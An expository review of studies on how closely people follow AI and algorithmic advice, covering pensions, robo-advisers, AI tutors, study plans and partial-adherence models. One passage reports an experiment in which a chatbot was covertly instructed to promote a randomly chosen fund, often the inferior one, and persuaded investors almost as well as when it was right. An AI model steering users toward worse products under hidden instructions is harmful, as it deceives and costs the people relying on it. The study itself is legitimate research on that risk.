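The pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* tested how far people move towards an AI system's portfolio. The 400 participants, South Korean employees aged 35 to 55, divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise their choice. Their bonus depended on how the final portfolio did in a simulation. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two recommendations. The risky one, from GPT-4 Turbo, put 30% of the money into a single very-high-risk product, while the cautious one, from GPT-4o, spread the money over ten products.

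The average distance between people's portfolios and the recommendation fell by only 21%, but this figure understates the influence of the advice because people made other changes at the same time. Most people (81%) revised their portfolios, and those who did moved about halfway towards the recommendation on average. The clearest measure of the advice's influence comes from comparing the two randomly assigned groups, whose final portfolios differed by 37% of the gap between their recommendations.

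Participants didn't know which model had advised them, and they followed the two models' advice about equally closely. Adding a short explanation didn't detectably change how closely they followed it. But people who happened to get the risky version ended up with eight percentage points more of their money in very-high-risk products, with no detectable change in the return they could expect for the risk they took.

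Some people may have followed the recommendation less closely because they overrated their own choices. After the task, 27% said their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% had such a portfolio. The overconfident group moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They were asked after deciding, so some of them may have been justifying the choice they had made.

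The experiment took about 20 minutes, so it couldn't test whether people would keep to a portfolio through a bad year. The researchers also asked GPT-4o the same question 100 times, and its most common portfolio came up only 16 times. A saver who asks a chatbot again every month could get a new plan each time, even if nothing had changed in the markets or in their own life.

Real customers also depart from recommendations. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial inside a French robo-adviser, covering 4,645 contracts. About 55% of customers accepted the recommended level of risk, whether or not they saw a chart explaining it. Most of the others chose more risk. Acceptance was mostly between 80% and 90% for the more cautious recommendations but below 40% for the second-riskiest, and many who rejected that one put everything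 into shares.

These rates leave out anyone who disliked the recommendation so much that they never signed a contract. Returning users were less likely to accept the recommendation than first-time users, but that doesn't show that experience put them off, because people who are happy with their portfolio have less reason to come back and choose another.

### A choice that binds later months

With a monthly savings plan, one decision at the start can determine where every later payment goes. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) studied such a decision in an online experiment, described in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Investors received 100 units of play money, convertible into real money, in each of six simulated periods. They first chose how much to invest every period, which they could not change later, and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index.

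One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. The first was better for anyone investing up to 66 units a period, and the second was better for anyone investing more. This was true no matter how the index moved, so one of the funds was always worse for each investor.

Some investors could discuss the choice of fund with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. They did not know that the chatbot had instructions to promote one of the funds, picked at random. In other groups, the chatbot supposedly came from the investor's bank, or the adviser was another participant who earned a commission for selling one of the funds. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who chose it after advice.

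| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the inferior fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. The same model picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally, so its bad advice didn't come from misunderstanding the problem. Warning people about a conflict of interest hardly helped. Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that the "bank" (another participant) would earn a bonus if they chose a particular fund, but not which one.

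In real life, an investor who had chosen the inferior fund would have had trouble noticing. After fees and before any growth, someone investing 50 units a period keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.68 units of each payment in the better fund and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.68 in the other. That loss of about 2% is hard to spot when the index rises by 30% or falls by 10% every period. A chatbot that promotes an inferior fund therefore needs to persuade a saver only once, and the saver may never notice the mistake from later statements.

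### Advice that savers can ignore

Some services recommend changes over time but leave the client to approve each one. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studied such a service in French workplace savings plans. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager whose records the study used. The service proposed a mix of funds at the start and emailed savers whenever their portfolios drifted too far from it. Savers could then log in and accept a correction, make a different change, or ignore the email.

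Few people signed up. By November 2018, employers had offered the service to 646,884 employees, of whom 189,918 had started the procedure. About 14,600 had subscribed, or 2.3% of those offered the service and 7.7% of those who started the procedure. Subscribers had to pay a fee, and some of those who didn't subscribe may have been content with the funds they already had.

Subscribers adjusted their portfolios after about 44% of alerts. When they made an adjustment, with or without an alert, they followed the robot's proposal about 85% of the time. Most departures from the plan therefore came from doing nothing. People taking medicine also miss doses without deciding against the treatment, but they can't go back and take a missed dose, whereas a saver can usually correct a portfolio the following month.

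Ignoring alerts cost subscribers little on average. Between September 2017 and June 2021, they earned 12.61% in total, and Bianchi and Brière calculate that the return would have been 12.85% if the robot had made every correction automatically. Some subscribers did much worse, and others gained by ignoring the robot. The average cost also depends on the period. With a different sequence of market rises and falls, ignoring alerts could have cost more or even been profitable.

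Subscribers earned considerably more than similar savers who had looked at the service and declined it. Those savers, whose portfolios had already been close to the robot's recommendation, earned 7.03%. Bianchi and Brière attribute the difference to subscribers keeping closer to their target mix, which meant buying shares after prices fell and selling some after they rose. However, subscribers chose to join, so they may also have differed from the others in ways missing from the data.

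People override advice less often when the system fills in the answer for them. Chak, Croxson and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 3,423 UK adults (*Improving Household Debt Management with Robo-Advice*, 2022). Participants decided how to split a sum of money between repayments on several imaginary loans. In one problem they had £1,000 and three loans, with annual interest rates of 22.5%, 45.9% and 49.5%. The best answer was to pay off the 49.5% loan completely, which took £879.04, and put the rest towards the 45.9% loan.

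People working alone lost 21.9% of the savings they could have made. Those who took the robot's free advice saw the best answer already filled in, and only 5.7% of them changed it. Taking the advice eliminated most of the loss, yet people turned it down in about a quarter of the problems. Those who declined or overrode it reported less trust in algorithms, though the researchers asked about trust only at the end.

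People learned almost nothing from using the robo-adviser. When it was no longer available, those who had worked through every problem without it had improved the most. Chak, Croxson and colleagues conclude in *Robo-Advice for Borrower Repayment Decisions*, a summary for the UK's financial regulator, that borrowers would probably need repeated access to the tool. Someone who has relied on such a system for years may also struggle to notice when its advice goes wrong.

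### The crash of 2020

The stock market crash of February and March 2020 tested whether clients would stay with an automated plan while it was losing money. An early loss can make people quit for the same reason any other early error can, and in a crash every client loses money at once.

Few clients of one leading French robo-adviser took their money out between February and April. Boulu-Reshef and Jones, in *Good old lockdown*, report that withdrawals, including closed accounts, rose from 74 in February to 141 in March, then fell to 66 in April. Between about 9,900 and 15,200 people had signed up by then, so at most about 1% of clients withdrew money in March. Clients also made 3,785 one-off deposits that month, up from 2,529 in February and far more than the number of withdrawals.

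Scheduled monthly deposits also rose, from 4,498 to 4,721, but the company was gaining clients at the time. Boulu-Reshef and Jones estimate that the crash and the first Covid lockdown each made the company's longest-standing clients less likely to make a scheduled deposit, although the two together did not double the effect. Some clients apparently paused their plans without withdrawing their savings.

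Withdrawal figures would also miss any clients who panicked and switched to a safer portfolio, selling shares at low prices but leaving the money in their accounts. The study has no comparison group of people who managed their own investments, so it can't show whether the robo-adviser kept clients calm or whether calm people had chosen to use one.

During the crash and an earlier market fall in late 2018, the French workplace savers with email alerts adjusted their portfolios after only 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% at other times. Because their shares had lost value, following the plan usually meant buying more of them, which is frightening when markets are falling. These savers departed from the plan by leaving their portfolios alone, which is much less drastic than selling.

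*Judge me on my losers* compared users of a robo-adviser on an online investment platform with similar customers who didn't use it, and found that the users lost significantly less in the crash. Their smaller losses could have come from the robo-adviser's own trades, though, rather than from the users' patience.

A survey after the crash suggests that robo-advisers kept their clients' goodwill. BenefitsPRO (2020) reported that 92% of investors with a robo-adviser were inclined to keep it, compared with 82% of those with a human adviser. The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and it may not have included people who had already left.

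### When the system carries out the plan

*On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) provides the best evidence on automatic execution. In the experiment, 742 people in the UK managed an imaginary £50 for ten weeks, and 100 of them, chosen at random, received their final balance in real money. Participants could hold cash, which lost 10% of its value every week, or risky assets with higher average returns.

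The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups before inviting them to join the ten-week study. One group invested without help. Another received weekly advice from a robot that took account of how much risk each person was willing to bear. In the third group, the robot carried out its advice unless the person overrode it.

| In week 10 | No robot | Advice only | Automatic execution |
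|---|---|---|---|
| Held only cash | 38.7% | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| Visited the platform | 35.9% | 42.4% | 55.8% |

Holding only cash was the closest participants could come to leaving the market. The 0.4% in the automatic group was a single person. The robot had no detectable effect on how many people joined, which was around 80% of those invited in each group. Automatic execution seems to help people keep to an investment plan without making them more likely to start one.

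The contrast between 25.2% and 0.4% is a little less impressive than it looks, because the rules made leaving unusually hard in the automatic group. An override lasted only one week, so someone who moved everything into cash and then forgot about the experiment would have had the money reinvested the following week. An ordinary robo-adviser doesn't reinvest money that a client has withdrawn.

In the other two groups, everyone's money started in cash and stayed there until they moved it, so some people holding only cash may never have invested. The difference in portfolios could also be small, because the robot recommended that the most cautious participants hold 93% in cash from week four. They could count as having left the market by moving the other 7% to cash.

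Lambrecht and colleagues estimate that automatic execution was still worth almost £7.50 to the average participant compared with having no robot, allowing for each person's attitude to risk. The automatic group also visited the platform most often, so automation didn't make people stop paying attention. About two thirds of these visitors only checked their portfolio or confirmed the robot's choice, and the rest changed that choice.

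The experiment cannot show what happens when the plan is bad, because the robot's advice was, by design, the best available. The robot would have carried out poor choices just as reliably, and in week ten 44% of the automatic group didn't look at their investments, even though everyone received weekly reminders.

Automation mainly changes what happens when a person does nothing. A saver who has to approve every payment can abandon a good plan by being busy, forgetful or briefly frightened. Once payments are automatic, the saver has to deliberately stop them, and the market may have recovered by the time they get round to it. This protects people on good plans from many impulsive decisions.

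The same protection costs people money when the plan is bad. Suppose someone pays $200 a month into a fund that earns 5% a year before fees. After 20 years, they have about $79,400 if the annual fee is 0.2% and $69,000 if it is 1.5%. The higher fee costs them more than $10,000, but in any one month the extra charge is only about 0.1% of the balance. That is easy to miss when markets often move by several percent, and no single event prompts them to reconsider. Those who do notice may be reluctant to leave because of the money they have already put in.

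The saver's circumstances may change too. The same person might lose their job and start borrowing on a credit card at 25% interest while the automatic payments continue. Every $100 that then goes into the fund instead of paying off the card costs about $25 in interest over a year and earns perhaps $5. A person who moved the money by hand would at least have to think about the payment every month.

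Adherence figures are also harder to interpret when a plan runs automatically, because a saver who has forgotten the plan can still have a perfect payment record.

AI agents are extending automatic execution beyond investment accounts. Some companies now offer paying subscribers agents that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. If someone following a diet had such an agent order the recommended food every week, the shopping would no longer depend on their motivation, but they would still have to cook and eat the food. The agent's records could show every order completed even if the food spoiled uneaten, and the orders would continue until the person told it to stop.

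## Keeping to AI-recommended study plans

A study plan works only if the learner does the studying, unlike a savings plan, which works even if software makes every payment. The learner may abandon the plan, or may keep completing every exercise but have an AI system do the work that was meant to teach them. The second failure is harder to spot because every exercise is still recorded as complete.

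### How much students use learning software

Adaptive learning software chooses each student's next exercise based on what they have already mastered, so students who use it regularly are following a recommended path. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online maths lessons, recommends at least 30 minutes a week. In 2022 its researchers reported an effect of 0.26 standard deviations for students who used it that much, enough to lift an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. But only 4.7% of students did, Laurence Holt writes in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). He says the shares for rival programs such as DreamBox and i-Ready were similarly low.

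Stanford's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) describes a newer study of about 200,000 American students, who used Khan Academy for about six hours a year on average. Over a 36-week school year, that is ten minutes a week, or a third of the recommended time. Test scores rose roughly in proportion to use. This surprised Emma Brunskill, one of the researchers, who had expected students to need a minimum amount of practice before they benefited. The study was not randomised, and Brunskill sits on Khan Academy's research advisory board.

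The newer study also casts doubt on the 0.26 figure. It estimates that each hour of practice in a year raises scores by 0.0047 standard deviations (cited in Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*). At that rate, 30 minutes a week for 36 weeks would raise scores by about 0.08, and a student would need 55 hours to gain 0.26. Some of the 4.7% surely practised for longer than the minimum, but much of their advantage probably came from already being keener or better supported, as with patients who take their placebo faithfully.

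Companies still publish comparisons of this kind. Boden (2025), in a report for the firm Amira Learning, found that Texas students who used its AI reading tutor for at least 30 minutes a week were 82% more likely to reach the expected standard than those who barely used it. These heavy users, too, may have been more motivated to begin with.

### Whole weeks without the tutor

Most children hardly used an AI reading tutor even when their schools had set aside time for it. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, report two randomised trials with 355 American primary-school students, who were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. Of those assigned to work on their own, 61% in one district and 53% in the other ever used the tutor. Average use, counting those who never started, was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week. In weeks when children used it, they averaged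 13 and 26 minutes, but they used it in only four or five weeks of programmes that lasted between 14 and 31 weeks.

Other children in the trials had a person beside them whose job was to keep them engaged, not to teach reading. These children practiced one minute more a week in the first district, a difference that could be due to chance, and 4.4 minutes more in the second. Their reading scores were no better, which is unsurprising because the extra practice totaled less than two hours.

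Small children don't set their own timetables, so they probably missed some weeks because no session was held. A trial in 83 government boarding schools in India suggests how much this can matter. All the schools had Khan Academy, and a randomly chosen group also got a staff member who kept the internet working, protected the weekly practice time and supervised it. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, report that use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week and maths scores by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. That gain is several times what the American estimate would predict for about 21 extra hours of practice. The supervisors also coordinated the exercises with teachers, so the extra minutes may not explain all of it.

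### Two years with Khanmigo

Khanmigo is Khan Academy's AI tutoring chatbot, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, students switched to Khan Academy exercises during these sessions and could open Khanmigo with one click. The other grades continued as before, often using other practice software.

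Students did the exercises for an average of about 30 minutes a week, but they made little use of the tutor, Khanmigo. Records from the second year show that 96% of students sent it at least one message, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The largest share, 39%, were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, which may be how people reply to a tutor that keeps asking questions. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often students wrote in it.

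Use across all schools appears to be lower still. Khan Academy reports in *Learning in the Open* that around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it.

Being offered the programme raised maths scores by an average of 0.08 standard deviations in the second year. This average includes students who had since left the remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of taking part raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations. They divided the effect of the offer by the share of time that students spent in the programme, about 0.6, which assumes that the programme helped students only while they were in it. If students kept some benefit after leaving, 0.14 is too high.

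Khan Academy stresses the 0.14 in its commentary on the trial. That is a reasonable estimate for a student who will attend all year, but a school deciding whether to buy the programme should expect an average closer to 0.08. Both figures come from random assignment, unlike the 0.26 for heavy users.

By the last term, 40% of the students in the study were no longer in remedial sessions, generally because their scores had risen above the cut-off. An app would record them as dropouts, although they had a good reason to stop. If Oreopoulos and Low had compared only the students who remained, they would probably have underestimated the programme's effect, because some of the students it helped most had left. Looking only at people who continue usually leads to an overestimate.

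Khanmigo itself probably contributed little to the gains, which were about what the same amount of Khan Academy practice achieves without AI. Students in the programme who mastered more skills improved more, but chatting more with Khanmigo was not linked to greater improvement once the researchers controlled for skills mastered.

### Finished exercises, missing practice

Students could skip the substance of an exercise long before chatbots existed. Holt describes a student who didn't understand a question in an online maths program and clicked each possible answer in turn. A chatbot makes this much easier, and the work it produces looks like genuine student work.

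*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on the problem, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbooks and notes. Others could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which would give them the answer if they asked. The rest had a version with guardrails, which was instructed to give hints rather than full solutions. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

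The table gives average scores out of 100. The scores for the two chatbot groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect.

| | Textbooks and notes | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. A version with guardrails raised practice scores by 127%, but students who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had used only books.

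The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that its reasoning errors on a practice problem hurt students on the matching exam problem. If students had studied its faulty solutions, they should have repeated the errors on the exam. Apparently they copied the answers without taking in much of the solutions, right or wrong. Their most common message to the chatbot was a request for the answer. A more accurate chatbot would therefore have raised their scores on the practice problems without giving them more practice at solving problems.

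Students with the ordinary chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those whose chatbot had guardrails thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. This kind of misjudgment is a particular danger on a long plan, where each correctly finished exercise seems to show that the advice is working. A learner can trust the plan more every week and discover only in the final exam that they have learned less than they thought.

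The experiment covered only four sessions, with the exam straight after the practice, so it can't show how the losses build up over a year. It also can't separate the effects of the two guardrails, because the same group got both the hints and the teachers' solutions.

### Ten years of maths homework

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It compares word problems with graph problems in the 2015 to 2025 records of ALEKS, an online maths program used in schools and colleges. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen.

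After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the time students spent on word problems fell steadily compared with the time they spent on graph problems. By 2025 the drop was 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In a separate set of placement tests, response times fell only when nobody was supervising, which suggests that the drop wasn't just a result of students getting quicker at word problems.

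The odds of answering a word problem correctly in a supervised test also fell, by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have got 60% right would now get about 53%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same student from 60% to 74%. A college that looked only at unsupervised results would conclude that its students were getting better at word problems.

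The 25% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. The researchers also couldn't see which students had a chatbot open, so they inferred AI use from the pattern of times and scores. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation for scores that drop when students are supervised and rise when they aren't. Many of these students were presumably following the program's path exercise by exercise without thinking the problems through.

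AI help doesn't always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test right after, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Students seem to have chosen how to use the AI, so the more diligent ones may have been more likely to use it as a tutor.

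The tasks may explain why this result differs from the Turkish one. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, which is a good way to learn facts about a new topic. A maths student who has AI do the working has little left to do. Whether a shortcut damages a study plan therefore depends on whether the student would have learned from the skipped step.

Guardrails may also make students more tempted to ignore the tutor. Khanmigo doesn't give answers, and most students didn't use it most of the time. The Turkish students, however, sent more messages to the version with guardrails than to the ordinary chatbot, and more as the sessions went on. But they couldn't open any other website, and their practice scores counted towards their grades. At home, a student who gets a hint instead of an answer can ask a different chatbot.

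### Leaving the recommended path

It is harder to find good evidence on whether learners who depart from a recommended path do worse. Yu, Jiang and Liao (2026), in *Better Plans, Better Outcomes*, studied the plans 252 computing students made for their own programming assignments. Students who kept closely to their plans got better marks in the midterm exam and the course as a whole.

The study used an unusual measure of adherence, though, counting students as highly adherent if the hours they spent and the difficulty they reported were close to what they had predicted. Someone who planned four hours, got stuck and worked for eight would count as departing from the plan, although giving up after four would probably have been no better. Strong students may also be better at predicting how long their work will take. The results therefore don't show that departing from a plan lowered anyone's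 marks.

Some departures from the plan are sensible. A student who has already mastered a topic uses the time better by skipping its exercises than by completing them all. Brunskill recommends that teachers pay attention to students' progress through the skills rather than their minutes on the software. To find out when departures hurt learning, researchers could randomly assign students either to follow the recommended path or to be free to reorder and skip steps, then give everyone the same unaided test.

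There is even less evidence on study plans that people get from general-purpose chatbots. Potel and Kumashiro (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, found hardly any empirical studies of people asking these chatbots for advice. Most of the research they reviewed covers chatbots built for coaching, and the studies are often small or short. The evidence that coaching chatbots sustain motivation is inconsistent. In one study of language learning, students' interest in practising with a chatbot dropped quickly after they used it, compared with practising with a human partner.

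In the two-year Tennessee trial, Khan Academy's software, not a chatbot, set each student's path from their test scores, and the school decided when they would practise. An adult who asks a chatbot for a six-month plan to learn Spanish has no timetable or teacher to keep them to it, but they chose the goal themselves, which few children in a remedial maths class did. We therefore can't infer from the school trials how long that person is likely to keep going.

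## Why a half-followed plan can be worse than none

Some plans leave people worse off if they follow them halfway than if they never start. A homeowner who rips out an old boiler and then abandons the renovation has a colder house than if they had left the boiler alone. But half-following a plan is often better than ignoring it. On Khan Academy, for example, students who did only part of the recommended practice still seemed to benefit.

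Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how this can happen even when every recommendation is correct for someone who follows them all.

### Mixing a plan with old habits

In their model, a person follows each recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise goes back to habit. Their behaviour over time is a mixture of the two:

policy carried out = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × habit

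A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation the person might reach, including ones they don't expect to reach. Someone who partly follows a plan acts on a mixture of two policies, π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base, where π_alg is the plan, π_base is habit, and θ is the weight on the plan. The mixture can produce worse results than either policy alone, because each action affects the situation the person faces next.

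Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example has five situations, or states. A person starts in State 1 and makes two moves, first to State 2 or State 3, then to State 4 or State 5, where they stay for good. The person gets 0.1 points for visiting State 2, 1 point for every period in State 4, and nothing in the other states. With a discount factor of 0.5, points in each period count half as much as points in the period before. Reaching State 4 after two moves is therefore worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.50, and passing through State 2 adds 0.05.

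Habit takes the person from State 1 to State 3 to State 4, which is worth 0.50. The plan takes them through State 2 instead, which is worth 0.55. But a person who follows habit in State 2, or the plan in State 3, ends up in State 5.

| First move | Second move | States visited | Value | Chance if θ = 0.5 | Chance if θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan | 1, 2, 4 | 0.55 | 25% | 81% |
| Plan | Habit | 1, 2, 5 | 0.05 | 25% | 9% |
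| Habit | Plan | 1, 3, 5 | 0 | 25% | 9% |
| Habit | Habit | 1, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 25% | 1% |

Multiplying each value by its chance and adding them up gives

average result = 0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95)

At θ = 0.5 the average is 0.275, little more than half of what habit alone would give. At θ = 0.9 it is 0.455, still below habit. The person has to follow more than 95% of the recommendations for the plan to beat habit, and even perfect adherence improves on habit by only 0.05.

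The plan leads people into a situation that only the plan handles well. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that State 2 could be a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. The doctor's usual routines may work for the old treatment but be wrong for the new one.

The bad instruction in State 3 is a separate and avoidable flaw. Nobody who follows the plan perfectly ever reaches State 3, so a designer who assumes perfect adherence has no reason to get that instruction right. If the plan sent people from State 3 to State 4, the average would be 0.50 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.90), or 0.40 at θ = 0.5. The repaired plan beats habit once θ exceeds 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the original. The remaining loss comes from people who start the plan and then revert to habit, which better instructions can't fix because these people are no longer following them.

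### How large the loss can be

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from partly following a plan has no upper limit. For any adherence level between 0 and 1 and any size of loss, there is a case where the plan that is best under perfect adherence leaves a partial follower at least that much worse off than if they had kept to their habits.

The proof uses the same five states with a discount factor close to 1, so the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The loss from being stuck in State 5 grows as the factor approaches 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, habit is worth 98.01 points and the full plan 98.11, but someone who follows the original plan 90% of the time averages 80.46. Giving up habit for the plan therefore risks a loss of nearly 18 points for a possible gain of 0.1.

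The theorem shows that such plans exist, but not that they are common. The loss is unlimited only when measured in points. As a share of what habit would have earned, it never exceeds half in the five-state example.

The losses were also smaller in a simplified medical simulation, where a doctor chose a low, medium or high dose depending on how ill the patient was. The best plan under perfect adherence gave low doses to healthier patients and high doses to sicker ones. If doctors who ignored the plan always gave low doses, recommending it regardless of adherence led to results up to 6.5% below the best achievable. The largest shortfall was about 1% if they always gave medium doses, and almost zero if they always gave high doses. The harm from ignoring a plan therefore depends heavily on what people do instead, which an adherence rate doesn't measure.

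### Lapsing and quitting

People in the model can lapse at one step and return at the next, but many real people follow a plan closely and then quit for good. The formula for the mixture relies on lapses at different steps being independent, which they aren't when people quit.

Suppose instead that a person follows each step with probability θ until their first lapse, then returns to habit for good. In the five-state example, people who quit at the first move take their usual route, so they lose nothing compared with habit. Only those who quit at the second move end up in State 5. The average result with the original plan is 0.50 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.90), the same as for random lapses on the repaired plan. At θ = 0.5, the average is 0.40, compared with 0.275 for someone who goes back and forth between the plan and habit.

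Quitting does less harm here because it keeps the person from going back to the plan in State 3. When every step helps by itself, quitting does more harm than lapsing at random. Over 20 daily doses with θ = 0.9, someone who lapses at random takes 18 on average, while someone who quits at the first lapse takes about eight.

Quitting is also a serious problem when a long plan harms anyone who starts but doesn't finish it. If people have a 90% chance of taking each next step, including the first, then 9% of them start and fail to finish a two-step plan, but about 78% start and fail to finish a 20-step one. Even with a 99% chance at each step, the longer plan would harm about 17% of them.

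Group averages can mislead for a similar reason. An average adherence of 50% might mean that half the group follows the whole plan and the other half follows none of it. Nobody then mixes the plan with habit, and the average result is (0.55 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.525, which is better than the 0.50 from habit alone. If everyone follows half the steps at random, the average result is 0.275. The widely quoted figure of 50% adherence among people with chronic illness doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

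### Interrupted treatment

Tuberculosis is the classic medical example of a treatment that patients need to finish. Standard treatment combines several antibiotics and usually lasts about six months, although patients often feel better within weeks. If they stop then, surviving bacteria can bring the illness back. Taking the drugs irregularly, or taking only some of them, can let resistant bacteria multiply. The illness is then harder to treat, and other people may catch the resistant strain.

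Untreated tuberculosis is often fatal, so even an interrupted course of treatment may well be better for the patient than none. The risk of not finishing doesn't necessarily mean a patient should refuse treatment. The argument that half-treatment is worse than none is strongest when we include the harm to others.

Drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly fit the five-state example better. If a patient abruptly stops clonidine, a blood-pressure drug, their blood pressure can climb quickly, sometimes higher than it was before treatment. Long-term steroid tablets such as prednisolone can suppress the body's production of the hormone cortisol, so stopping them suddenly can be life-threatening. In both cases, the patient's old habit of taking no tablets was much safer before treatment than it is once the body has adapted to the drug.

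Quitting some drugs suddenly partway through treatment can cause harm that people who never start them don't face. Doctors usually reduce this danger by lowering the dose gradually, so the plan needs to include instructions for stopping. An AI system that explains only how to take such a drug leaves out what someone who wants to quit will need.

### Advice that allows for lapses

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose recommending whatever gives the best result at the person's expected adherence level. In the five-state example, they would recommend habit when θ is below 0.90 and the repaired plan when it is above. They prove that advice chosen this way never does worse than habit on average, and that its results never get worse as adherence rises. A doctor reasons similarly when choosing a slightly less effective drug for a forgetful patient because missing a dose of it matters less.

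An adviser can ignore adherence when a decision has no effect on the situations that follow, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients. The best recommendation is then the same for every adherence level θ. Lapses still do some harm, but they don't leave anyone with a half-finished plan.

The guarantee holds only if the adviser knows both θ and what the person does when they lapse. When θ is uncertain, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that planning for the lowest plausible value gives the best worst-case result. But if the adviser plans for θ = 0.85 and the person would have followed 98% of the steps, this caution lowers the result from 0.54 to 0.50.

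An adviser who quietly gives someone an easier plan because they seem unreliable also takes a decision away from them. It would usually be better to describe both plans and explain what happens to people who stop halfway. Some people might then follow the harder plan more closely, which the model rules out by treating θ as fixed.

### Merchants and warehouse workers

A trial at a car-parts company may look like evidence that half-following a plan backfires. The company's software flagged slow-selling products for removal from stores, but merchants overrode 71% of its recommendations, often to keep the products. Kesavan and Kushwaha reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* that the company ignored the overrides in a random selection of stores and honoured them in others. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according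 to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

Stores that honoured the overrides made 5.77% less profit than stores that followed the software completely, so following some of the advice was worse than following all of it. But every store in the comparison had the software, so the trial can't show whether following some of the advice was worse than having none.

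For new products, the overrides raised profits by more than 23%. According to George Mason University, the merchants could ask suppliers how a new part was selling through car dealerships.

Partial following can also help in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model. If State 5 gives 2 points a period instead of none, someone with θ = 0.5 averages 0.775, well above both habit and the full plan. This can happen only when neither the plan nor habit is the best possible policy. The improvement in the model is luck, because the lapses are random, whereas the merchants could tell from information they had when to depart from the advice.

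A later trial at a spare-parts chain, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and profits were 4.92% higher than with automation alone. Correcting the inputs may work better than overriding the result because the algorithm can then use the new information in its recommendation, though two separate trials don't prove this. Similarly, a runner with a sore knee would probably do better to report it in the training app than to skip sessions without explanation.

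At Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, researchers changed an algorithm's packing instructions to allow for how workers would depart from them. Packers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, attribute some of these departures to workers knowing a better solution and others to instructions that were hard or tiresome to follow exactly. Their new algorithm predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance.

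The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, switching to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The time saved is the more convincing result, because some of the drop in switching would be automatic if the new instructions specified a larger box from the start. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the method could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

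The Alibaba trial supports adjusting advice to expected behaviour, but it didn't test a long plan. Packing one box badly has little effect on the next, whereas quitting a drug halfway changes what the patient can safely do next. A direct test would randomly assign people to no plan, a demanding plan or a plan designed for people who will follow only part of it.

### Learning how closely a person follows

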